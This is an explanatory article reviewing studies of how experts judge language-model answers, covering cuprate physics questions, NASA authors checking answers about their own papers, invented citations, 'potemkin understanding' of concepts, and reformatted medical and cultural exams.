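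There are still good reasons to think the library helped. More than half of its experimental papers (961) had to come from publishers, while all 1,553 theoretical papers from the same reviews were free online. A system searching the open web could therefore find about twice as many of these theoretical papers as experimental ones. The web systems also cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints. But the team gave NotebookLM another advantage by instructing it to prefer experiments to theories and to summarise the major points of view, which is close to what the graders were looking for.

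### Ten lines of evidence

One of the 67 questions was "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?" Physicists use doping, which means altering a cuprate's chemical make-up, to change how many charge carriers it has. Some think that at a particular doping level, called the quantum critical point, a cuprate would pass from one state of matter to another even at absolute zero. Fluctuations around this point might explain much of the material's strange behaviour at higher temperatures.

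The experts expected ten lines of evidence, including a low-temperature peak in the heat needed to warm the material and electrical resistance that falls linearly as the material cools. Others come from ultrasound, from the voltage that a temperature difference produces, and from quantum oscillations, which show electrons behaving as if they had become much heavier. NotebookLM and the custom system both mentioned the heat peak, the linear resistance, and a change in how a magnetic field deflects the current. Neither mentioned ultrasound, the voltage from a temperature difference, or quantum oscillations.

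A student could find either answer clear, well organised and supported by references, and see no sign that most of the expected evidence was missing. The experts noticed because they had a list of what to look for.

According to Guo and colleagues, key papers that the systems missed were in the library but never mentioned quantum critical points. The custom system converted the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then retrieved the passages whose numbers were closest to the question's. A paper that reports an odd ultrasound result without mentioning critical points will not have numbers close to the question's. A physicist connects such a paper to the question by knowing what a critical point should do to sound waves. Questions like this are good tests because the answer depends on links that no paper states in the question's words.

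The language model may not have caused this failure, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the custom system's answer from the passages that the search had fetched, and a physicist given the same few passages might have left out ultrasound too. The grades apply to the whole system, so concluding from them that the model could not connect ultrasound to the question risks underestimating its understanding. Giving the model the ultrasound paper and asking whether it bears on the question would distinguish a failure of the model from a failure of the search.

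### Old claims, speculation and unread figures

The experts also asked about the symmetry of the electron pairs that form in cuprate superconductors. A pair's state can be much the same in every direction (s-wave) or change sign from one direction to another (d-wave). NotebookLM correctly answered that the evidence strongly favours d-wave. But it added that researchers had proposed s-wave pairing for one class of cuprates, and that other evidence pointed to d-wave. Later papers, also in the library, had overturned the s-wave claim, so the answer was wrong to present the dispute as unresolved.

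This is much like Collins's mistake about the Einstein Telescope, when he relied on an answer that had been right ten years earlier. It also shows a weakness in grading for balance. A system instructed to summarise several points of view will do so even if the disagreement has been settled, and the experts did sometimes find that NotebookLM presented competing views to excess. A better test would be to ask the model which of two published claims still stands and what changed people's minds.

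In the same answer, NotebookLM wrongly cited neutron scattering as evidence about the pairs' symmetry. Neutron scattering cannot measure that symmetry, and none of the references mentioned the technique. Two of the references were not about cuprates.

The experts also found that the systems confused speculation with consensus. The web systems sometimes repeated a theorist's interpretation of an experiment without caveat, in the same authoritative tone as everything else. Specialists avoid this partly because they know whose claims to take seriously, an ability Collins called domain-specific discrimination. Confining a system to a chosen library provides some of that knowledge, because experts have already used it to recommend the reviews.

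The systems also had trouble with figures. The experts asked how large vortices are in these superconductors. Vortices are small whirlpools of current that form around a magnetic field passing through the material. The experts wanted a particular published image that shows the vortices as bright patches. Measured against the image's scale bar, the patches are about 100 ångströms, or ten billionths of a metre, in size. Only Perplexity and the custom system regularly supplied images, and neither found this one. Perplexity often returned sketches and artistic renderings from presentations. The custom system took real figures from the library but chose them largely by their captions and could not reason from the data they showed.

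All six systems gave satisfactory answers to "At what level of doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO?" LSCO is a well-studied cuprate, and at this transition its charge carriers switch from behaving like positive charges to negative ones. Papers state the doping as a number, often in a sentence that contains both "Lifshitz transition" and "LSCO", so a system can find it by matching words. The question therefore tests retrieval, and an expert who asked only questions like it would have seen little difference between the six systems.

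### How far to trust the grades

The people who wrote the questions and graded the answers are also authors of the study. They knew the field well, but a grader who wrote the question is likely to look for the answer they would have given. Several other authors work at Google, which makes NotebookLM. Blind grading should have guarded against favouritism, but NotebookLM's answer about the quantum critical point included a remark that it had been given only excerpts. A grader could have guessed from this remark that the answer came from one of the two library systems.

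The study had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so we don't know what a cuprate specialist would have scored. Collins's markers also graded answers from gravitational-wave physicists, which provided a baseline for the other scores. A panel pooled its knowledge to produce the ten lines of evidence, but the question asked for a concise answer, so a single physicist might well have given four or five.

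Guo and colleagues report standard errors and significance tests in their preprint and its supplement, but not inter-rater agreement. This omission matters more than usual because experts in this field favour different theories and may disagree about what a balanced answer contains. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than their scores, because the team kept an expert's grade only if that expert had graded all six answers to the question on the same criterion, so a harsh grader lowered every system's average. Even high agreement would not prove the grades correct, since experts can overlook errors when they have no checklist.

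The experts graded only first answers, though several found that the systems improved when questioned further. The systems date from 2024. By November 2025, some of the panel had noticed that newer models handled text better, but their general impression was that the models still could not find the right plots.

### Newer tests in the same field

Eun-Ah Kim, who led the cuprate study, also helped create a test with definite answers. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 original problems in condensed matter theory, the branch of physics that includes superconductivity. Experts wrote problems they would expect a strong graduate student to solve, and a program marked the answers right or wrong. GPT-5 solved 30%, and the average for 17 models was 11.4%.

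Experts found that small departures from a textbook case often made models fail. In one problem about magnets, some models predicted a symmetry-breaking transition, although the magnet described lacked that symmetry. In another problem, about what limited the efficiency of a simulation, models often answered with the "sign problem", a notorious obstacle in simulations of this type. Some gave the real cause once told there was no sign problem.

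Pan and colleagues concluded that the models of 2025 could not serve as research assistants. But problem writers could test their drafts on four models, and a problem went to review only if all four failed. This selects for mistakes as well as difficulty, because even a correct response is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. A second expert checked each problem but evidently missed some mistakes.

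Physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited the benchmark, repairing 29 of its 50 problems and discarding one. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised average scores from 61.0% to 87.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and from 53.5% to 85.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6-Sol solved all but one of the 49 remaining problems at least once in four attempts. The original experts had underestimated the models' understanding because they put too much trust in their own questions.

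Not all the faulty problems had wrong official answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61%, so even if it always solved the 20 sound problems, it must also have matched the official answer on about ten of the 30 faulty ones. Many of the repairs probably supplied a missing assumption or convention. Ansari and colleagues say that this did not make the physics easier, but the sign problem is a reason for caution. A sentence that removes an ambiguity may also remove the need for the judgement the question was meant to test. The auditors could also see the models' answers, and a persuasive derivation may have influenced them.

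These problems each have one correct answer, so they are a weak test of how current models handle contested evidence. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly by having GPT-5 mini read about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and score, from 0 to 5, how strongly each supported nine proposed mechanisms. The results followed a history that specialists would recognise, in which an early consensus that atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs gave way to competing explanations after the discovery of cuprates.

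Cheng and colleagues tested the scores on 50 papers by rewording the instructions and changing the model, and the overall pattern held. But no experts graded the scores blind, and a model can misread a paper the same way every time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretation of them, or tell whether one paper cites another to support or attack it. The cuprate experts had wanted the systems to make both distinctions.

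When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques, support in papers on superconducting elements, such as lead, shifted from atomic vibrations towards other mechanisms. They suggest that researchers may be starting to reinterpret these elements. A specialist would probably be suspicious of this result, because atomic vibrations are the textbook explanation for these elements and one of the most secure results in the field. The shift may come from the weighting instead.

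Language models that compile databases can also record predictions as measurements. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) describes a database of 3,137 records, each with the sentence its value came from. An early version listed a transition temperature of 109 kelvin for bulk iron selenide, which superconducts only below about 8 kelvin. The figure was for a layer one molecule thick on another material. Lu added automatic checks, then had two other language models compare 500 of the records that passed with the original papers. The first model found 38 temperatures that were calculated rather than measured, 15 of which the database listed as measurements.

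## NASA scientists check answers about their own papers

The cuprate specialists noticed missing evidence because they had listed what to expect. Scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia were even better placed, because they judged a system's answers about their own papers. Authors know what they claimed and what their figures show, and can look up anything they have forgotten. If they miss a mistake, it is probably not because they don't know the subject.

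For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) began with two scientists on their team, one who works on the noise that moving air makes and one who works on finding flaws in materials without damaging them. Between them, the two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on every answer. The team sorted the comments into 20 kinds of error in seven groups: incorrect answers, hallucinations (plausible inventions), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine information, poor formatting, and technical failures.

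Ten other Langley scientists, with 10 to 45 years of experience, then tested the list. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions, three about each paper and three that drew on all of them. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong, with no hint of what to look for. Then they used a checklist of about 30 questions based on the team's list, such as whether the answer ignored a major section or whether every detail of a citation was correct.

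### An old model and sixty sentences

The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023. The team wanted a model small enough to run on local computers, as some institutions' security rules require. Like the custom system in the cuprate study, Mixtral worked from passages that a search program chose for their similarity to the question. It received about 60 sentences, each labelled with its paper's title and section, rather than whole papers. The team told the model to rely on those sentences, cite its sources and say when it could not answer.

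The model's age had a large effect on how often it made mistakes. Current models can read a whole paper, including the figures, so they would probably miss far fewer sections and tables. Age had less effect on what the scientists chose to check, though it may have had some. With fewer obvious mistakes to distract them, readers could pay more attention to the references, but they would also have less reason to be suspicious.

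Newer models still invent references. In *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models, all but one from 2025, for lists of computer science papers. Depending on the model, 14% to 95% of the citations were invalid. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access. The newer ones cited far more, so they produced more fake references per answer. Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models with real search results still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

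### What the scientists noticed

When they read freely, all ten scientists caught answers that misinterpreted a paper, but only one caught invented citation details, by noticing a mistake in their own name. For some of the errors, the table shows how many scientists noticed each one.

| Kind of error | Reading freely | Using the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
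| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Misread a table, figure or equation | 3 | 0 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented a page, section, table or figure number | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

No row adds up to more than ten, so the second column seems to count only scientists who had not already mentioned the error.

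The eight in the last row is hard to reconcile with the study's text, which lists only five experts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 7) who found invented citation details with the checklist. According to the text, experts 1, 2 and 6 noticed missing source materials, and experts 2 and 10 noticed information credited to the wrong place. Those three groups together contain eight people, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues may have pooled them in the table. But the other two findings appear to have their own rows, with matching counts of three and two. Pooling would also count expert 6 twice, since expert 6 had already spotted the misspelt name. The text may give only examples. Martin-Boyle and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the safe reading is that the checklist led at least five more scientists to find invented citations.

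The scientists always used the checklist on their second reading, and nobody reread the answers without it, so rereading alone may account for some of the increase. It probably doesn't account for most of it, because the five scientists who had noticed no self-contradiction on the first reading, and the seven who had noticed no misread table or equation, still noticed none on the second. But there may have been no more of those errors to find.

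Scientists who read the answers freely also found errors that the checklist would have missed. Three noticed invented technical content, which was not on the list because the team had not seen it in its first 68 answers. One of them had asked what a diffractive optic is. The system answered that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, but left out diffraction, the principle the device is named for. Any checklist, including the rubrics that researchers use to grade medical advice, can miss kinds of errors that its makers have not seen.

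### Why authors skip the references

The scientists read mainly for meaning. One asked how diffractive optics are made and received a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong", the scientist said, but the description did not answer the question. Another asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation". The system operates only in a crash, which cannot be nominal, and the answer did not account for this.

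The scientists were also strict about technical precision, and all of them compared answers with the papers. That comparison lets an expert catch errors like those the team found in its first 68 answers. One answer gave the differences between a simulation and an experiment as up to 16%, but the source gave a range of 1% to 14%. Another changed the paper's symbols, which made an otherwise reasonable explanation formally wrong.

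Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists neglected citations because they did not know that models often invent them, and because checking them takes time. Another reason may be that scientists know their results better than their citation details. Somebody who ran an experiment may see immediately that 16% is too high, but few people know the page numbers of their own articles, let alone the digital identifiers, and an invented identifier looks just like a real one. People do, however, notice mistakes in their own names without checking.

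The system's design probably made citations especially unreliable. The instructions required specific citations, but the labels on the sentences gave only titles and sections. To give a complete reference, the model would often have had to guess the journal, the identifier and the page. In the first 68 answers, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. By skipping the citations, the scientists were therefore skipping the part of the answer for which the model had the least evidence.

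A librarian could have found most of the invented citations, but probably only someone who knew the field would have objected to the answer about nominal operation. Mathematicians who referee AI-written proofs have a related problem, because only someone who knows the earlier work can detect a missing citation.

### A consistent answer about the wrong noise

One scientist asked how a simplification called the compact assumption affects high-frequency "BVI noise" from a helicopter. BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, in which a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a mathematical term abbreviated BVP.

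The rest of the answer was about monopole noise, which a blade makes by pushing air aside. According to the answer, the compact assumption saves computing time but can introduce errors at high frequencies, and modelling the blade with additional lines reduces these errors. These statements are consistent with each other, and some may be correct for monopole noise. But the answer should have covered BVI noise, which is dipole noise and comes from changing forces on the blade.

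A reader who did not know what BVI meant could find no contradictions in the answer, but the paper's author rejected it at the first line. Martin-Boyle and colleagues use the example to show how one invented detail can lead to more errors, though the wrong expansion of BVI may not have caused the others here. The question also mentioned "thickness noise", another name for monopole noise, so the search program would probably have fetched sentences about monopole noise however the model expanded BVI. Asking the model what BVI stands for, and then which kind of source produces it, would help to show whether the wrong expansion or the fetched sentences caused the later errors.

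### How the scientists tested the system

The scientists asked 188 questions across both stages, which the team sorted into 11 types. Only nine were requests to confirm or identify a simple fact. The scientists most often challenged a paper's assumptions or evidence (29 questions) or asked about its methods and how to improve them (28). They also asked about the context of the research (25), its practical uses (24), technical details (24) and the meaning of a concept (20). The rest of the questions were about procedures, future research, knowledge from outside the paper and calculations.

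Questions about criticism, methods, context and practical uses produced the most errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues take this as a sign that the system was weakest at interpretation. But these types made up 106 of the 188 questions, so they would have produced many errors even if they were no harder than the others. Requests for technical details and questions about practical uses are a better comparison because they were equally common, and the requests for technical details produced fewer errors.

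Several scientists designed their questions to test the system. One made part of a question easy and part very hard to see how far the system could go. Another wrote misleading questions to see whether it would simply agree. Some also doubted their own verdicts, wondering whether an unexpected answer was a fair response to their question.

Most of the scientists gave the system credit for admitting ignorance. When it declined to estimate numbers from a figure it could not read, one scientist called this "a very virtuous response". But the system also said that a paper did not state the design of a microphone array, when the paper's whole purpose was to explain that design. An author recognises that claim as false, but a rater who has not read the paper might reward it as an honest admission of ignorance.

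The scientists could also be too harsh. One complained that the system understood a paper only "at a very remedial level". That may be a fair criticism of the whole system but not of the model, which had seen only selected sentences, as with the cuprate questions. Some scientists also asked questions that needed outside knowledge, although the team had told the model to use only the papers.

### What the developer called the same errors

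In the first stage, the team's language-model specialist and the two scientists separately labelled the scientists' comments. They produced 49 labels, of which 20 were shared, 14 were the specialist's alone and 15 were the scientists' alone. The specialist had labels for missed figures, missed table data and references to the wrong equation. The scientists more often considered the effect on a reader. Several of their labels were for "misleading" answers, and others were for praise, such as "thorough". The team later dropped "misleading" because almost any error can mislead.

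One answer described the testing of a microphone array but left out the main early test, where researchers had learned most of their lessons. The developer labelled this as missing information. The scientist also saw a mistake about the order of events. Because the developer worked from comments the scientists had already written, the comparison shows how the developer and the scientists describe errors, but not which errors a developer would find alone.

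### How far the result reaches

The ten scientists were volunteers from one research centre, and they judged one system. Each read only answers about their own papers, so nobody could measure inter-rater agreement. A scientist who did not notice an invented table number may have been less careful than one who did, or may have had none to find. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted the people who noticed an error but did not count the errors that the scientists missed in both readings. The study therefore cannot provide a false acceptance rate, with or without the checklist.

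Evidence from peer review suggests that experts often neglect citations. Samar Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One of the citations had an author named "Firstname Lastname". The sample includes only accepted papers, so it does not show how many invented citations reviewers caught. But in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers admitted that they did not check references thoroughly.

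A tool that points out errors may not change what people do about them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit AI-written drafts about Mars exploration papers that most of them did not know. One version of the software gave ordinary source citations for the system's answers, while the other broke the answers into separate claims and showed which had no match in the papers. The second version lowered average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers kept about as much of the draft as before. But the study measured editing by counting changed words, so correcting one crucial number would barely affect the result.

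The scientists at Langley found the checklist tiring, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that software check routine details such as citations and table numbers. Asking another language model for its opinion is a poor way to do this. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models sort 50 valid citations from 50 invalid ones, the models averaged 38%, worse than guessing. Their own program instead looked up titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations in published papers, and people confirmed 739 of them as invalid. Such a search can show that a cited paper exists, but not that an answer reports its contents correctly. Four of the Langley scientists, working without the checklist, found answers that had mixed up the contents of real sources.

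## Models that define a concept correctly and then misuse it

When the system at Langley described a diffractive optic without mentioning diffraction, the scientist could immediately reject the answer. A correct definition is harder to interpret. Teachers take one as evidence that a student understands an idea, and they are usually right. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct definition from a language model can be misleading evidence of understanding, and they tested seven models to measure how often this happens.

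Mancoridis and colleagues introduce the problem with an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to fill a gap in a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When they asked separately whether the two words rhyme, it answered no.

### Why exams work on people

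A teacher can't ask a student to sort every poem ever written into haikus and non-haikus, so the teacher asks a few questions and infers how the student would answer the rest. This inference is fairly safe because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the middle line will expose the mistake.

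Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *H* is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that distinguishes *f*\* from every other interpretation in *H*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches *f*\* on the keystone but differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The term comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

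Keystones are a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. If a model can misunderstand haikus in a way that no student ever has, examiners have had no reason to write a question that would catch it. A model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample drawn the same way, but the exam doesn't show how the model will use the concept outside the exam, which is usually what the examiner wanted to know.

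### One definition and three tasks

The study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions themselves. A definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the rhyme scheme and say that the whole poem is in iambic pentameter. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

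The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classify.** The model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority verdict became the answer key.
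- **Generate.** The model produced an instance under constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy, or a passage that showed two biases while avoiding a third.
- **Edit.** The model changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. It might have to add a line of dialogue to a Reddit post to make clear that the writer was not assuming the worst.

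The researchers judged the generated and edited literary examples, a program checked the games, and psychologists judged the biases. According to the study's main text, a majority of experts decided whether the generated biases were correct, but according to its appendix, six psychologists each judged all seven models on two biases. That makes 84 verdicts on 77 answers, too few for most answers to have had more than one judge. The study doesn't report inter-rater agreement for any of its three domains.

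The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share for classification. A classification rate of 1 therefore means the model did no better than chance. The table shows the published classification rate and the plain percentages of wrong answers.

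| Model | Classify, published rate | Classify, % wrong | Generate, % wrong | Edit, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28 | 40 | 40 |

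Each model generated only about 30 examples, so most of the gaps between models in that column could be chance.

The results differed sharply between domains. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of examples but failed 63% of the time when it had to construct a game, and Gemini 2.0 failed every time. On psychological biases, by contrast, the models disagreed with the psychologists' verdicts on 31% to 41% of the Reddit posts but failed at most 27% of the time when they wrote their own examples, and Claude 3.5 never failed.

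The tasks themselves probably explain part of this pattern. Whether a stranger on Reddit is overestimating how much other people notice them is a matter of opinion, and three other psychologists might have produced a different answer key. To construct a game, a model might have to fill in a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers, so that one player's best strategy is to choose the first action with an exact probability. Someone who understands the concept could still make an arithmetic mistake.

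### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models misapplied each concept consistently or contradicted themselves. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then classified each one as an example or non-example in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03.

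A rater could therefore have caught many of GPT-4o's mistakes by asking it to check its own work, as with "out" and "soft". The same check would have helped much less with R1, which rarely contradicted itself but failed more than half of the editing tasks.

An automated test applied the same idea to questions from a standard exam. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade the answers. In one case, a model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked that answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and the published rate of 0.62 is double that figure. According to the study, this is a lower bound, because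 the test misses cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as right. But some of the errors may not be misunderstandings. The models also had to write subtly wrong answers for grading, and if a model accidentally wrote a right answer, marking it right would count as an error.

### What the critics say

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that people memorise definitions too. Students pass exams by learning definitions and standard problems without understanding much, and others can give examples of an idea they could not define. The study did not test people on its tasks, so the human rate is unknown. The commentary's guess is below 20–30%.

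Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Hand-picked examples can't replace a human score. Their answer to the objection that a definition alone is too weak a test of understanding is better. When they also required models to classify some examples correctly, later performance improved only modestly. Even so, their standard was strict, because a model counted as understanding a concept only if it then classified ten more examples correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each question, would do that only 35% of the time.

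The commentary also says that doubling seems designed to make the numbers bigger. A reasonable case for doubling is that it corrects for lucky guesses, as the adjustment to the Dennett experts' score did. But "0.55" is easy to misread as 55% of classifications wrong, when the models got about 28% wrong. The commentary wrongly halves the generation and editing rates too, which the study had not doubled. The models failed those tasks about 40% of the time, not 20%.

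### Whether newer models still do it

All of these models are now old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the 32 concepts on models from 2026. Related tests suggest that the gap between stating a rule and using it has narrowed but not disappeared.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three models on an invented world where quantities in four domains decay at the same rate. The models had to work out the rule and then apply it, and none of the 15 trials passed every stage. In 23 of 60 calculations, the model got the direction of the change right but its size wrong. Typically, the model had named the decay rule correctly but then calculated with ordinary physics.

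In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini played a market game in which it described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but followed one in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one version of the game it described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and followed one in 25.9%. The paper concludes that the gap had closed, but its table gives a gap of 14.8% for that version. The model probably described a correct strategy without following it as often as it followed one without describing it, which would make the two totals equal.

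Models do better when they are given the definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and two other recent models on documents that define words in their own way. One question concerned a contract that required a distributor to report unauthorised use of trademarks. A model answered it incorrectly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. Models answered 95% of questions correctly with a short explanation drafted from the document, but only 71% with one they had written from prior knowledge. Together with the physics result, this suggests testing models by giving a familiar word or law an unfamiliar meaning and checking whether they keep to it.

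Recent models are also unreliable at judging definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on thousands of definitions from an international standard, some genuine and some with a phrase removed or words swapped. The models caught altered definitions much more reliably than they accepted genuine ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most tended to look for faults or even invent them.

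### The same exam in a harder form

Another way to test how much a correct answer shows about a model's understanding is to ask about the same subject in a different form. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, using multiple-choice questions that Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists have to answer.

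The team changed the questions in four ways. Where a question listed several statements and offered answers such as "1 and 3", they removed the combinations and asked which statements were true. They also removed options such as "C and D are correct" and had the model select every correct answer. In other questions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". They removed all the options from the last group, so the model had to write an answer.

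The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% after the first three kinds of change. Lucky guesses explain little of the fall. With five options, a model that knew 72% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 77%, so removing the guesses would lower its score by only five or six points. The strict marking, which requires all five statements to be judged correctly, probably matters more. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time, whereas in the original format, being sure about one or two statements may rule out most of the options. Much of the fall may therefore reflect partial knowledge that earned full marks in the original format.

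A change of form can also favour a model that has learned nothing. MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on the altered Polish questions than on the originals because it was prone to choosing "None of the answers is correct", which was always the right answer to the altered ones. Test format can also lower a score. An earlier version of the test included a sample answer in the instructions, which some models tended to copy. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted what the models could output, the average score of another medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on unaltered questions, so the earlier score had seriously underestimated what the model knew.

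A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the written answers. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1%. To check the marking, six medical experts judged a sample of answers from other models. After Lasik and colleagues excluded one expert as an outlier and discarded faulty questions, the remaining experts accepted 220 of 743 answers and DeepSeek accepted 270, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.649. These figures imply that DeepSeek accepted about 83 of the 523 answers the experts rejected (roughly 16%). The experts objected to invented medical terms and to errors in extra material, while DeepSeek's marks depended more on whether an answer resembled the official one. The study did not test the leading commercial models.

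### Recognising an answer and explaining it

The gap was far wider in a test on the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo customs with the help of native speakers. One asked what it means to a family when a kola nut breaks into exactly five pieces. Models answered each question both by choosing from four options and by writing two to four sentences. A linguist who is a native Igbo speaker graded the written answers to 59 of the questions, given in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two.

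On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its written answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, and 26.0% of its written answers were fully correct. For every other model, that second figure was at most 4.5%, although several wrote almost flawlessly.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions reward pattern-matching, and one of their questions supports this. The question is about a proverb on sharing things first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family. One wrong option says people must divide everything into equal individual shares to promote "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard the proverb could rule that out. Llama 3.3 scores 99.0% on the English version of the multiple-choice test, so the wrong options are probably too easy to spot.

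The low written scores depend on one linguist's standards. The linguist marked accuracy and richness of detail separately, but the two marks were identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be rich, but that does not explain why no accurate answer was marked down for lacking detail. Gemini 2.0 Flash also graded the other models' answers. It agreed closely with the linguist about the quality of the language (a weighted kappa of 0.833) but hardly at all about accuracy (below 0.115), which it marked much more generously. Because there was no second human rater, it is unclear how much of that disagreement was due to the linguist. The models were also old by 2026, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

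### An exam for the people who wrote the paper

If a machine can write well about a subject without understanding it, a well-written paper no longer shows that the researcher who submitted it understands the subject, since a machine may have written it. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who submit a paper sit a supervised exam on it. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the paper and the researcher's account of their contribution, then writes questions and marking criteria. Some are multiple-choice questions about what the paper reports. The others ask the researcher to explain a choice that the paper does not justify, explain a concept it relies on, or describe the conditions under which its main finding would fail.

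Payan and colleagues tried the exam on 31 researchers, who each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about someone else's paper that they had received the day before. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen own-paper score would be higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. This rises to 93% without the multiple-choice questions, which barely separated the two groups on their own because anybody could search the paper for the answer. Even at the best cut-off, the exam would have wrongly flagged about one in five people answering questions about their own work.

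An average of 49.7 is low for people who did the research. Time pressure and rigid marking explain some of the low scores. One researcher, who lost marks for their explanation of something they had devised, protested, "I made this up myself". But some of the gaps in knowledge were real. A researcher who scored 17.5 on background concepts in their own paper admitted to using standard statistics without always understanding why. This is the reverse of potemkin understanding, because the researcher could use a method but not explain it. It supports the critics' point that people, too, can have one of these abilities without the other.

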